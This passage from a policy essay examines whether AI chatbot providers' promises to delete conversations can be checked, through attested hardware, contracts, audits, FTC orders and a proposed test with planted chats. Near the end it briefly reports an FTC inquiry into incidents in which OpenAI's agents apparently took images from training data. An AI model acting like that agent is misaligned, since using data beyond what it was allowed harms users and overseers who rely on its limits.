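But the key is also data, and anyone who has its 32 bytes can copy them. If the provider holds the key, users have to trust that it destroyed every copy, just as they had to trust that it destroyed every copy of the chat. The provider can keep track of one small key more reliably than a large collection of files, but outsiders can't check the key's destruction any more easily.

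Customers who control their own encryption keys can cut off access to their stored data without asking the provider. OpenAI offers this to businesses as Enterprise Key Management. But destroying a key only makes the data encrypted with it unreadable. If the provider copied the text elsewhere while the model was processing it, or saved a memory or safety label separately, those records would remain readable.

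### Protected hardware and a public log

A provider can protect a question while the model processes it by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's owner should not be able to see inside. In remote attestation, the computer's hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and an outsider can check that statement.

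Meta uses both in a system called Private Processing. It runs WhatsApp's message summaries and, since May 2026, Incognito Chat, a private mode of Meta AI that saves nothing on the server, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes what happens when somebody asks a question, for example about a blood test:

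1. When the server starts, its processor calculates a hash of the first layer of software, a short number that would change if anyone altered the code. Each layer checks the hash of the next one before loading it.
2. The user's phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates to hide the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone sends a random number.
3. The server's software creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that ties together the software's hashes, the phone's random number and the new public key.
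4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, which made the processor, and that the random number is its own. It also checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded the software in a log that outsiders can consult, and that the software has not expired.
5. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the question so that only the software inside the protected environment can read it.
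6. The model answers, and the software keeps no record. It has no database, so the phone has to send the earlier messages again with each new question. It also discards the key-value cache, the kind of leftover from which ORISA recovered deleted chats on phones.

If the checks succeed, the user has good evidence that a genuine chip ran a particular program during that conversation. Finding out whether the program keeps copies requires examining its code, which Meta has committed to releasing to eligible researchers. Users can also switch on a report that records what their phone sent and the attestation it received. A user who later doubted Meta's promise could give that report to a researcher to compare with Cloudflare's log.

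The third premise can hold by design for these conversations. A researcher can investigate whether the server keeps copies before any breach, lawsuit or FTC demand. Meta would also find it harder to change its policy secretly. If a court ordered it to start saving chats, the company would have to run different software, and users' phones would reject that software unless it appeared in the log.

Users still have to trust several things. Meta does not make public its models or its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the models). Cloudflare's log is a simple list without a Merkle tree, a mathematical structure that would help outsiders notice if somebody rewrote old entries. Meta also makes the WhatsApp app, which handles the question before encrypting it, though this is less of a concern than a server would be because anyone can examine the app on their own phone.

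Web searches leave the protected environment. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per question, each of up to 100 characters, which is enough to include health details such as "LDL cholesterol 190 age 54 statin side effects". Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can see the queries or turn searching off. But if the search company stored a query, a claim that nobody kept the conversation would not cover it.

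### Flaws that the attestation missed

Attestation covers only what the processor measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of Meta's system before launch. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

In one case, the server loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken its measurements. An insider at Meta could have used those files to load extra code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid. In another, the attestation report did not include a random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have replayed its old report indefinitely to make phones anywhere send their messages to a fake server.

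Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits considers the problems mistakes in carrying out the design, not faults in the basic idea. But before the fixes, a phone could have completed all its checks while an insider was copying the messages. Much of the assurance therefore came from experts who studied the system closely, and users will need another such review each time Meta changes it.

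The public log has had problems too. Each time Cloudflare signs a new entry in one of the log's sections, a counter called the epoch goes up by one. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections in May 2026 and found that 30 were still at their first epoch and the other 10 had not started. This raised doubts about whether the outside check was working when Incognito Chat launched, though it did not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. Under the schedule in the October white paper, Meta publishes its list of withdrawn software every three hours, so that section's counter should now rise several times a day, and anyone can check whether it does.

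### Attacks on the chips

All of this depends on the processor's security. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's system and found no way in the source code to get around its limits, but warned that the AMD and Nvidia technologies beneath it are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose author supports the technology, says the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year.

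Some recent attacks require physical access to the server. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, an attacker attaches a device to the server's memory and recovers secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. Anyone with a signing key could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to Meta's white paper, AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from indirect clues such as how the processor uses its cache.

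That exclusion makes a deletion promise harder to check. Chipmakers can reasonably expect a data centre to restrict physical access to its machines, but here the company controlling access is the one that made the promise. A provider can publish a list of approved machines, as Meta does, so that a key from any other computer is useless, but a dishonest provider could still attack a machine on its own list.

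But it would have to do so deliberately and hide the work from its own staff. In the Alexa and Everalbum cases, by contrast, data survived because the companies' ordinary systems didn't delete it. Attested hardware protects much better against failures like these than against a provider determined to cheat.

### What Apple, Google and OpenAI offer

Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the system to keep no personal data after it sends its answer, "including via logging or for debugging", which rules out a common excuse for keeping copies.

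In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company will publish all the software for inspection and let researchers use live machines in a research mode. Apple also keeps a permanent list of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent suppliers, so breaking one supplier's chip should not be enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview period, so the earliest users may not have had all of them.

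Apple's promise is credible partly because it is narrow. Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that a system can leave no trace of users' data if it only answers requests, but probably not if it also trains on those requests. Users of a system that never trains on their chats don't need the uncertain tests for traces in a trained model.

Google's Private AI Compute has offered outsiders less to check. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists Pixel phone features that use the system, such as summaries in the Recorder app. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and said that deeper independent checks would come later. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the review. They found a timing weakness that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google rated the risk low because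 traffic from many users would make it hard to link a request to one person. The review is useful expert evidence, but users can't repeat it, and it describes the system as it was in 2025.

OpenAI began testing a comparable service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the service keeps prompts and answers encrypted while attested hardware processes them. Anthropic and the research firm Pattern Labs jointly published a paper on the same approach, which sets out how a provider could protect both the customer's data and its own model.

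### Zero data retention and security certificates

Most businesses that want a provider to keep nothing rely on a contract. Under zero data retention, OpenAI promises eligible customers who connect their own software to its models that it won't keep their prompts or the answers after processing a request. A footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic warns that its version doesn't cover certain usage metrics and may not cover data that outside websites process during a web search.

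Ordinary ChatGPT users can't get such a contract. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

A contract gives the customer a right to sue, and it is a serious commitment from a company that wants to keep its business clients. But it doesn't let the customer inspect the company's servers. A hospital that sent OpenAI a patient's blood test results would receive the same answer whether or not the company kept a copy.

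Security certificates add an outside auditor, who usually tests a sample of the company's procedures. Suppose a provider's deletion system fails for 1% of requests, at random, and an auditor checks 25 of them. The chance that all 25 look fine is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. The auditor would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Even a sample that large would not help if the surviving copies were in a storage system the auditor didn't know about.

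### The need to detect misuse

Providers object that they need readable records to catch people who misuse their models. An attacker can split a plan across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring over time.

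For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models in June 2026, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to every version of Fable and Mythos. The rule applies regardless of subject, so it covers a hospital's question about a blood test as well as a request for help with hacking.

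Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. OpenAI agreed that some threats become visible only across several conversations, but said it could look for them without letting its staff read the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies in August. Within weeks Anthropic announced its own alternative, which reached public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

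| | Anthropic's standard rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic for at least 30 days | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who looks for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
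| Who investigates a warning | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |

The two newer schemes make deletion easier to check, because a customer that stores the conversations can erase them itself. But the customer still has to trust the provider, whose software must read the text to look for misuse. The customer would need something like attestation to know that the software doesn't keep a copy.

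The schemes also make some investigations harder. A warning sent to the customer is useful if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but much less useful if the customer is planning an attack. OpenAI could act on the signal it receives, but it couldn't read the conversations to check for a false alarm unless the customer agreed to share them.

Meta's Incognito Chat goes further. Models inside Private Processing may classify a request, but Meta designed the system so that the company can't learn the result, even from the amount of data moving between the models. If somebody made a dangerous request 200 times, the chatbot could refuse each time, but Meta might never notice the attempts. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its maker can't see what people ask it. Families who believe a chatbot harmed a relative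 could also struggle to scrutinise it, because the company would have no record to produce.

On the other hand, hackers can steal any record that a provider keeps for safety, and courts can demand it. The 2025 preservation order affected so many people because OpenAI had their chats to preserve. The case for readable logs is strongest for models that can help somebody break into a computer network and for accounts that have already raised suspicion. It is much weaker for keeping every question that every user asks. But a provider that keeps nothing until it becomes suspicious will sometimes lose the early evidence, and no design described here prevents that.

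### Copies on the recipient's phone

Protected servers would not have solved Snapchat's problem, because the copies in the FTC's complaint were on recipients' phones. Attestation by the phones might have solved part of it. If Snapchat's servers had sent snaps only to phones that could prove they were running the genuine app, the third-party apps for saving snaps would have failed. The videos left outside the app's private storage would still have survived, because the genuine app put them there. Attestation also cannot stop a recipient from photographing the screen with another phone.

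The technology suits chatbots better because the user's message goes to the provider's own computer, which is the machine that attestation describes. But the answer goes to a person, and TechRepublic points out that users of Incognito Chat can still copy it or take a screenshot. This matters little when someone asks about their own blood test. It matters more in a WhatsApp group, where one member can ask for a summary of what the others wrote and keep it for as long as they like, even if Meta's servers keep nothing.

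## What an order against an AI provider would need to contain

Most chatbots do not run on attested hardware, so holding their providers to deletion promises depends on legal supervision. The fourth premise is that an order can keep a company's later claims true. Snapchat's order relies for much of this on outside assessments every two years. The FTC has required similar reports from many companies, and researchers who have read some of them found them weak.

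### What assessors check

The law professor Chris Hoofnagle examined reports on Google and TRENDnet, which makes internet-connected cameras. Tushnet (2016), in *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy*, reports that Hoofnagle considers the FTC's work, chiefly its settlements, the country's most important privacy regulation. But according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, many policymakers wrongly believe that an assessment is as rigorous as a formal audit.

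*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) reports that Google and Facebook chose a type of review called an attestation, in which managers describe the company's privacy program and the assessor looks for evidence that the description is true. Google's managers listed seven points, such as having a written program and employees who worked on it. The assessor confirmed, among other things, that Google had published a privacy policy, trained some of its staff and given managers a form to fill in when a privacy issue arose.

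An assessor working this way would confirm that a company had a deletion policy but would not test it by deleting data and then looking for it, as an auditor in the stricter sense would.

Gray found no sign that the companies had mapped where users' data went, which an assessor would need to know before looking for surviving copies. The assessors also seemed to ignore privacy promises outside the official policy. Snapchat, for example, warned in its privacy policy that deletion was not guaranteed, but promised on its app-store page that messages disappeared forever. An assessor who read only the policy could have found nothing wrong.

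Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have done some of this work and described it in passages the public cannot see. Still, according to the FTC, Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking during the period covered by its first assessment, and the public version of that assessment does not mention this.

Facebook's privacy assessments were no more effective. Its assessor certified the company's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Press reports about the scandal prompted the FTC's investigation, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

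Publishing the reports would let outsiders spot such gaps. EPIC (2014) sought this for Snapchat's assessments, as it had in other privacy settlements, without success. It later brought a freedom of information case to obtain Facebook's assessments (EPIC's *FOIA Cases*). Snap need only keep its later assessments on file until the FTC asks for them, so possibly no outsider has read them.

### Twitter's answer about former users

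An order also lets the FTC question a company, but the company may answer a slightly different question from the one asked. In 2010 Twitter settled with the FTC over weak security and came under an order that barred it from misleading users. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from November 2020 to January 2022, later accused the company of evading a question about deletion.

Zatko told a Senate committee in September 2022 that the FTC had asked whether Twitter deleted people's information when they left. According to Zatko, Twitter's chief privacy officer said the company had deliberately replied "we deactivate users", and warned that "this ruse is not going to hold up" because other regulators were asking too (Nextgov, *Whistleblower Explains How Twitter Easily Skirted FTC's Data Security Enforcement*, 2022). Zatko also confirmed to the senators that Twitter did not delete the data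 when people closed their accounts (Senator Hirono's office, *Hirono questions Twitter whistleblower about user data*).

Zatko, whom Twitter had fired, was repeating what a colleague had said about the FTC's question. Gizmodo's *Twitter Misled Regulators About Deleting Users’ Data When They Nixed Their Accounts* reports that the company called his wider disclosure a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies. No regulator appears to have publicly confirmed the allegation. But Twitter told CNN only that it deactivated accounts and started a deletion process, and declined to say whether it usually completed that process.

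If Zatko is right, the order failed because the agency asked a good question, then accepted an answer that did not address it without asking the obvious follow-up about what happened to the data next. An order for an AI provider should therefore define deletion so that the company cannot substitute another word.

### Facebook's 2019 order

The FTC's defenders can fairly reply that these complaints are about old orders. The order Facebook accepted in 2019, along with a $5 billion penalty, requires assessors to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves rather than rely mainly on what managers tell them. The FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive must personally certify compliance and risks penalties if the certification is false.

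Assessors seem to have found more problems under the new style of assessment. In 2023 the FTC said that Facebook's independent assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program. Reports in the older style had rarely included such findings.

Hoofnagle, Woodrow Hartzog and Daniel Solove noted in an opinion piece that critics thought the fine and the new oversight trivial compared with Facebook's profits, and two commissioners dissented. The blogger Dissent quoted the passage in a 2019 post, *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge*.

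The 2019 Facebook order also sets a deadline for deletion, which the Snapchat order did not. When users delete content, Facebook must erase it from its servers or de-identify it within 120 days, with exceptions for legal duties and safety. The same rule for chatbots would not require providers to erase training copies, which they usually de-identify before use. An order against an AI provider could borrow the Facebook order's rules for assessors but would need a stricter definition of deletion.

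### The Snapchat order rewritten for chat logs

An order against an AI provider could reasonably follow the eight-part structure of Snapchat's order. The changes below assume that the FTC has a case against a provider whose deletion promises were false.

Part I, the ban on misrepresentation, could stay, with a definition of "delete" added. "Delete" would mean erasing a conversation and everything made from it, wherever the provider or its contractors store them. Words such as "remove", "deactivate" and "no longer see" would count as deletion promises wherever users would take them that way. The provider would have to state any exception in the box where the user confirms the deletion.

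Part II of Snapchat's order, which requires a privacy program, lists the unauthorised collection, use and disclosure of information as risks. An order against an AI provider would add keeping information for too long. It would also require a map of every data store, showing what each one holds, who can open it and how a deletion request reaches it. Engineers could not put user conversations into a new system until that system was on the map.

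Each store would have its own deadline. The figures here are only illustrative, but several are close to what OpenAI or Anthropic already promises.

| Store | Deadline after the user presses "Delete" | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log and uploaded files | 30 days | A legal duty to keep them |
| Backups | 60 days | A legal duty to keep them |
| Safety and human-review copies | 30 days | Two years for a flagged chat, if the provider recorded the reason when it flagged it |
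| Memories made from the chat | 30 days | The user chooses to keep them |
| Contractors' copies | 30 days | The same as for the provider's own copy |
| Training set | 90 days, and before the next training run | A legal duty to keep them, but no use in training |

If a court told the provider to preserve deleted chats, the order would require the provider to put a notice beside the "Delete" button within a week, unless the court forbade the notice. In 2025, OpenAI took more than three weeks to explain a preservation order to its users, and it did so in a blog post.

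For the assessments in Part III, assessors would need direct access to the storage systems and the right to choose their own samples. Gray points out that earlier FTC cases offer useful models. An order against the shopping-rewards company Upromise required the FTC to approve the scope and design of the assessment in advance. Another order, against a car-loan company, gave the agency access to the outside monitor's staff and working papers.

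Gray goes further and suggests that the FTC should hire and direct the assessors while the company pays. That would remove a conflict of interest, since an assessor hired by the company may not be hired again if it reports too many problems. Federal law restricts how agencies receive outside money, but Gray argues that the law allows these payments if they are part of a program to prevent further violations.

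The assessor would publish the results every year, including how many tests failed, which data stores the tests covered, and how many deleted chats turned up in the backups. Some details, such as how to get into the backups, would have to stay secret.

**Part IV** covers records. Snapchat's order already makes the company keep documents that cast doubt on its compliance. The new order would also require the AI provider to log every failed deletion, without the text of the chats, and to report any fault to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Gray notes that companies under an order have a reason to stay quiet about misusing data, because outsiders often never discover it. Reduced penalties for companies that report promptly might encourage them to disclose it.

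A senior executive would swear to each report, as Everalbum's settlement required. An oath alone is not enough, because a company can be mistaken, as Amazon was when it believed it had fixed Alexa's location records. The executive should therefore also certify what the company tested, when, and what it found.

**Parts V to VII, staff and changes of ownership.** Snapchat had to give relevant staff a copy of its order. An AI provider should also give its engineers the name of someone at the FTC they can contact directly, because engineers are most likely to know about a forgotten database. If the provider were sold, it would have to complete all pending deletions before handing over any user data.

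Part VIII sets the order's duration at twenty years, and a list of named storage systems would probably become inaccurate in that time. The map would solve most of this problem, because the duties would apply to whatever stores the provider had at the time. For larger changes, the FTC can reopen an order if changed conditions or the public interest require it.

The order would create its own privacy risk, because assessors would search through other people's conversations. The search tool could reduce that risk by reporting only whether a test phrase was present and in which data store.

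### Three hundred planted chats

The most useful new term would be a deletion test, which nobody appears to have required of Snapchat. The assessor would open ordinary-looking accounts without telling the staff who run the deletion system, and write chats that each contain a different canary phrase. The assessor would then delete the chats and, after the deadlines pass, search every store on the map for the phrases.

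Suppose the assessor deletes 300 planted chats and finds none of them. If 1% of deleted chats really survived, at random, the chance of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The result would be even less likely at any higher survival rate, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a shortcut, the assessor can divide 3 by the number of chats, which also gives 1%.

If users of a large provider deleted 10 million chats a day, a 1% failure rate would still leave 100,000 of them behind daily. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the assessor would need to plant about 30,000 chats. A script could write that many easily, although the provider might notice so many similar accounts.

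The result covers only the stores that the assessor searched. If the provider had copied every chat to a database missing from the map, all 300 could still be stored there. The assessor could look for missing stores by leaving some planted chats undeleted and tracing them through the provider's access logs. The provider would need to explain any system that read one of these chats but did not appear on the map. The assessor could still miss a system that kept no log or that the provider was deliberately hiding.

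The assessor can also use the undeleted chats to check that the search works. If it finds only 80% of them, the limit on the survival rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it finds none, its failure to find the deleted chats is no evidence that they are gone.

The test also needs to cover each kind of chat. Amazon's system erased audio and left transcripts, so a test using audio alone would have passed. An assessor who divided the 300 chats equally among six kinds, such as text, photos, voice and shared links, would have only 50 of each. Even if none of the 50 turned up after deletion, the survival rate for that kind could still be as high as 5.8%. Each kind therefore needs its own 300 chats. These should be planted throughout the year, because a test run in June would miss a fault that lasted for one week in March.

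Finding a single chat that should have been deleted would be more informative than finding none. It would prove that the system had failed at least once, and the assessor could trace why.

### Separate terms for training sets and weights

The order could require the provider to put a random tag on each de-identified training copy and to keep the list matching tags to chats separately, under tight control. When a user deleted a chat, the provider would look up its tag and erase the training copy. The tags would make the training set slightly less anonymous, since someone who stole both the list and the data could put names back on the chats. A provider that found this risk too great could instead erase whole batches of training data on a fixed schedule.

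The order would forbid the provider from starting a training run until it had removed from the training files every chat deleted before a stated cut-off date. Assessors would search those files for planted phrases, as they would search any other data store.

The order would have to demand less for model weights, because tests of a trained model often miss what it has learned. The provider would have to tell users plainly that deleting a chat does not remove its influence from existing models. It could claim otherwise only with evidence from a method the assessor had approved. If a model reproduced a deleted chat, the provider would have to block the output at once and exclude the chat from the next model's training data. The assessor could also check later models for phrases from the deleted and undeleted test chats.

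With terms like these, the fourth premise is plausible for chat logs. The order would probably expose a broken deletion system within a year and show the public the failure rate, though it could not guarantee that every promise was true. The premise is weaker for training sets, where the provider supplies the files, and weakest for weights. Under the terms Snapchat accepted in 2014, the premise depends mostly on the company noticing its own mistakes and telling the FTC.

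### Destroying the model

The harshest term available is an order to destroy models, which the FTC used to make Everalbum destroy the face-recognition models it had built from customers' photos. The agency later obtained similar terms in 2022 from the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over its use of face recognition on shoppers.

The remedy suited Everalbum because users' faces were central to its models, which made the models largely the product of the alleged wrongdoing. If the company had erased only the photos, it would have kept most of what it gained from them.

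A provider could argue strongly, however, against an order to destroy a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable. American courts expect an FTC remedy to have a reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. Suppose the provider wrongly trained such a model on a million deleted chats averaging 1,000 tokens each. Those billion tokens would be only 0.005% of a training set of 20 trillion, so the provider would have gained very little from them. Destroying the model would waste a huge investment and cut off customers who had nothing to do with the violation.

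The wording used for Everalbum would also cover many AI models, because it applied to any model developed even partly from users' data. AI companies often build new models from old ones or train them on an older model's answers, so one model covered by the order could put most of a company's products at risk.

A good argument against sparing large companies' models is that, if the FTC destroys only those of small companies, a company becomes safer from the remedy as it grows. A first deception offence usually brings no fine, so a large provider that trained on deleted chats might lose nothing.

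A graded remedy would be fairer. The provider would always have to erase the training copies. If it had used the chats for fine-tuning, where they might be a large share of the data, it would also have to discard the fine-tuned version and repeat that stage without them. This costs far less than training a frontier model from scratch. The order could set a date for retiring the underlying model and require a successor trained without the chats. It would require the model's immediate destruction only in the worst cases, such as when the model kept reproducing private chats despite filters, or when the company had knowingly trained on chats it had told users were deleted.

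Destruction is also hard to verify, because model weights are files that a company can copy as easily as a chat log. If the company has already published the weights, nobody can recall them.

### Who could impose these terms

The FTC could propose all of these terms in a settlement, and a provider that wanted to avoid years of litigation might accept them. If the provider refused, the FTC would have to prove its case, and the terms would then be subject to court review.

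A court can throw out an order that is too vague. After a file of patients' data leaked from LabMD, a medical testing company, the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw the order out because it did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. Parts of Snapchat's order use much the same language, although Snapchat agreed to them. A duty to erase backups within 60 days is far easier to enforce, so an order with that much detail should also be safer in court. The *LabMD* ruling binds judges in only three southern states, but a company that does business nationwide can usually appeal there.

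*AMG Capital Management*, the 2021 Supreme Court ruling, limits the money the FTC can recover, but the agency can still ask a court for an order about future conduct. The ruling weakens the FTC's bargaining position, because a provider facing its first case knows it will probably not have to pay compensation soon, if ever.

The maximum penalty of $53,088 applies to each violation of a final order, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a deletion program fails for 100 days and 10,000 chats survive. The maximum is about $5.3 million if the court counts each day and about $531 million if it counts each chat. Gray warns that people often overestimate these penalties, partly because the law treats a continuing failure as one offence per day. The drafters could reduce this uncertainty by stating that each chat kept past its deadline is a separate violation, though a court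 might not accept that.

The proof needed to enforce an order also depends on whether it comes from the FTC or from a judge. When a company breaks the FTC's own order, the government can seek penalties by showing that a violation is more likely than not. When a company breaks a court's order, the FTC has to bring a contempt case and meet a higher standard of proof.

The FTC already has an investigation that might lead to such an order. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agency spokesperson has confirmed the demands the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. The FTC has not published them. The best account of their contents is in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), where an unnamed source said the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and the companies' privacy policies.

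That account doesn't mention deletion logs, retention periods or lists of storage systems, but the demands probably cover some user data. OpenAI's agents took images from the company's training data, which was a security incident, and those images were surviving copies of users' uploads. Deutscher suggests that ChatGPT's handling of medical records may be another concern. Documents about privacy policies could also show why a help page says that a chat is "scheduled" for deletion.

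The FTC plans to make senior executives testify as well. Testimony could help with questions about deletion, because an investigator who hears "we deactivate users" can immediately ask what happens to the data. OpenAI has said it will "engage constructively". International Business Times notes that the demands do not establish that either company broke the law.

State attorneys general can act under their states' consumer protection laws. Many of these laws allow penalties for a first offence, which the FTC usually cannot get. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Press accounts of the suit do not mention deletion, but a settlement could still include terms on how OpenAI stores conversations, because states often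 negotiate broad promises about a company's future conduct.

California's Delete Act, which the state's privacy agency enforces, requires data brokers to have an independent auditor check their compliance with deletion requests every three years, starting in January 2028. This applies even to brokers that haven't been caught lying. However, the law defines a data broker as a business that sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, so it doesn't cover a chatbot provider's own users. California's legislature could extend the same duty to AI providers, which may be a more realistic way to get regular audits than waiting for an FTC case against each company.

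**European regulators.** The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires a provider to be able to show that it follows the law's principles, including the rule against keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The provider must also keep records of its data processing, with time limits for erasure where possible. These records are a rough version of the map. Regulators can demand information, audit a company and enter its premises. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

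These powers can produce detailed results. After reviewing Facebook in 2011 and 2012, Ireland's regulator required 45 specific privacy changes, according to Gray, while Facebook's American assessor was working from criteria written by Facebook's own managers. But a company can often demonstrate compliance with documents, and European law does not require anyone to create test chats, delete them and check whether they remain. Individuals still have more leverage in Europe than in the United States. A ChatGPT user in Berlin who doubts that a chat was deleted can complain to a regulator, which must investigate to the extent appropriate. The FTC also accepts complaints, but it does not resolve individual cases.
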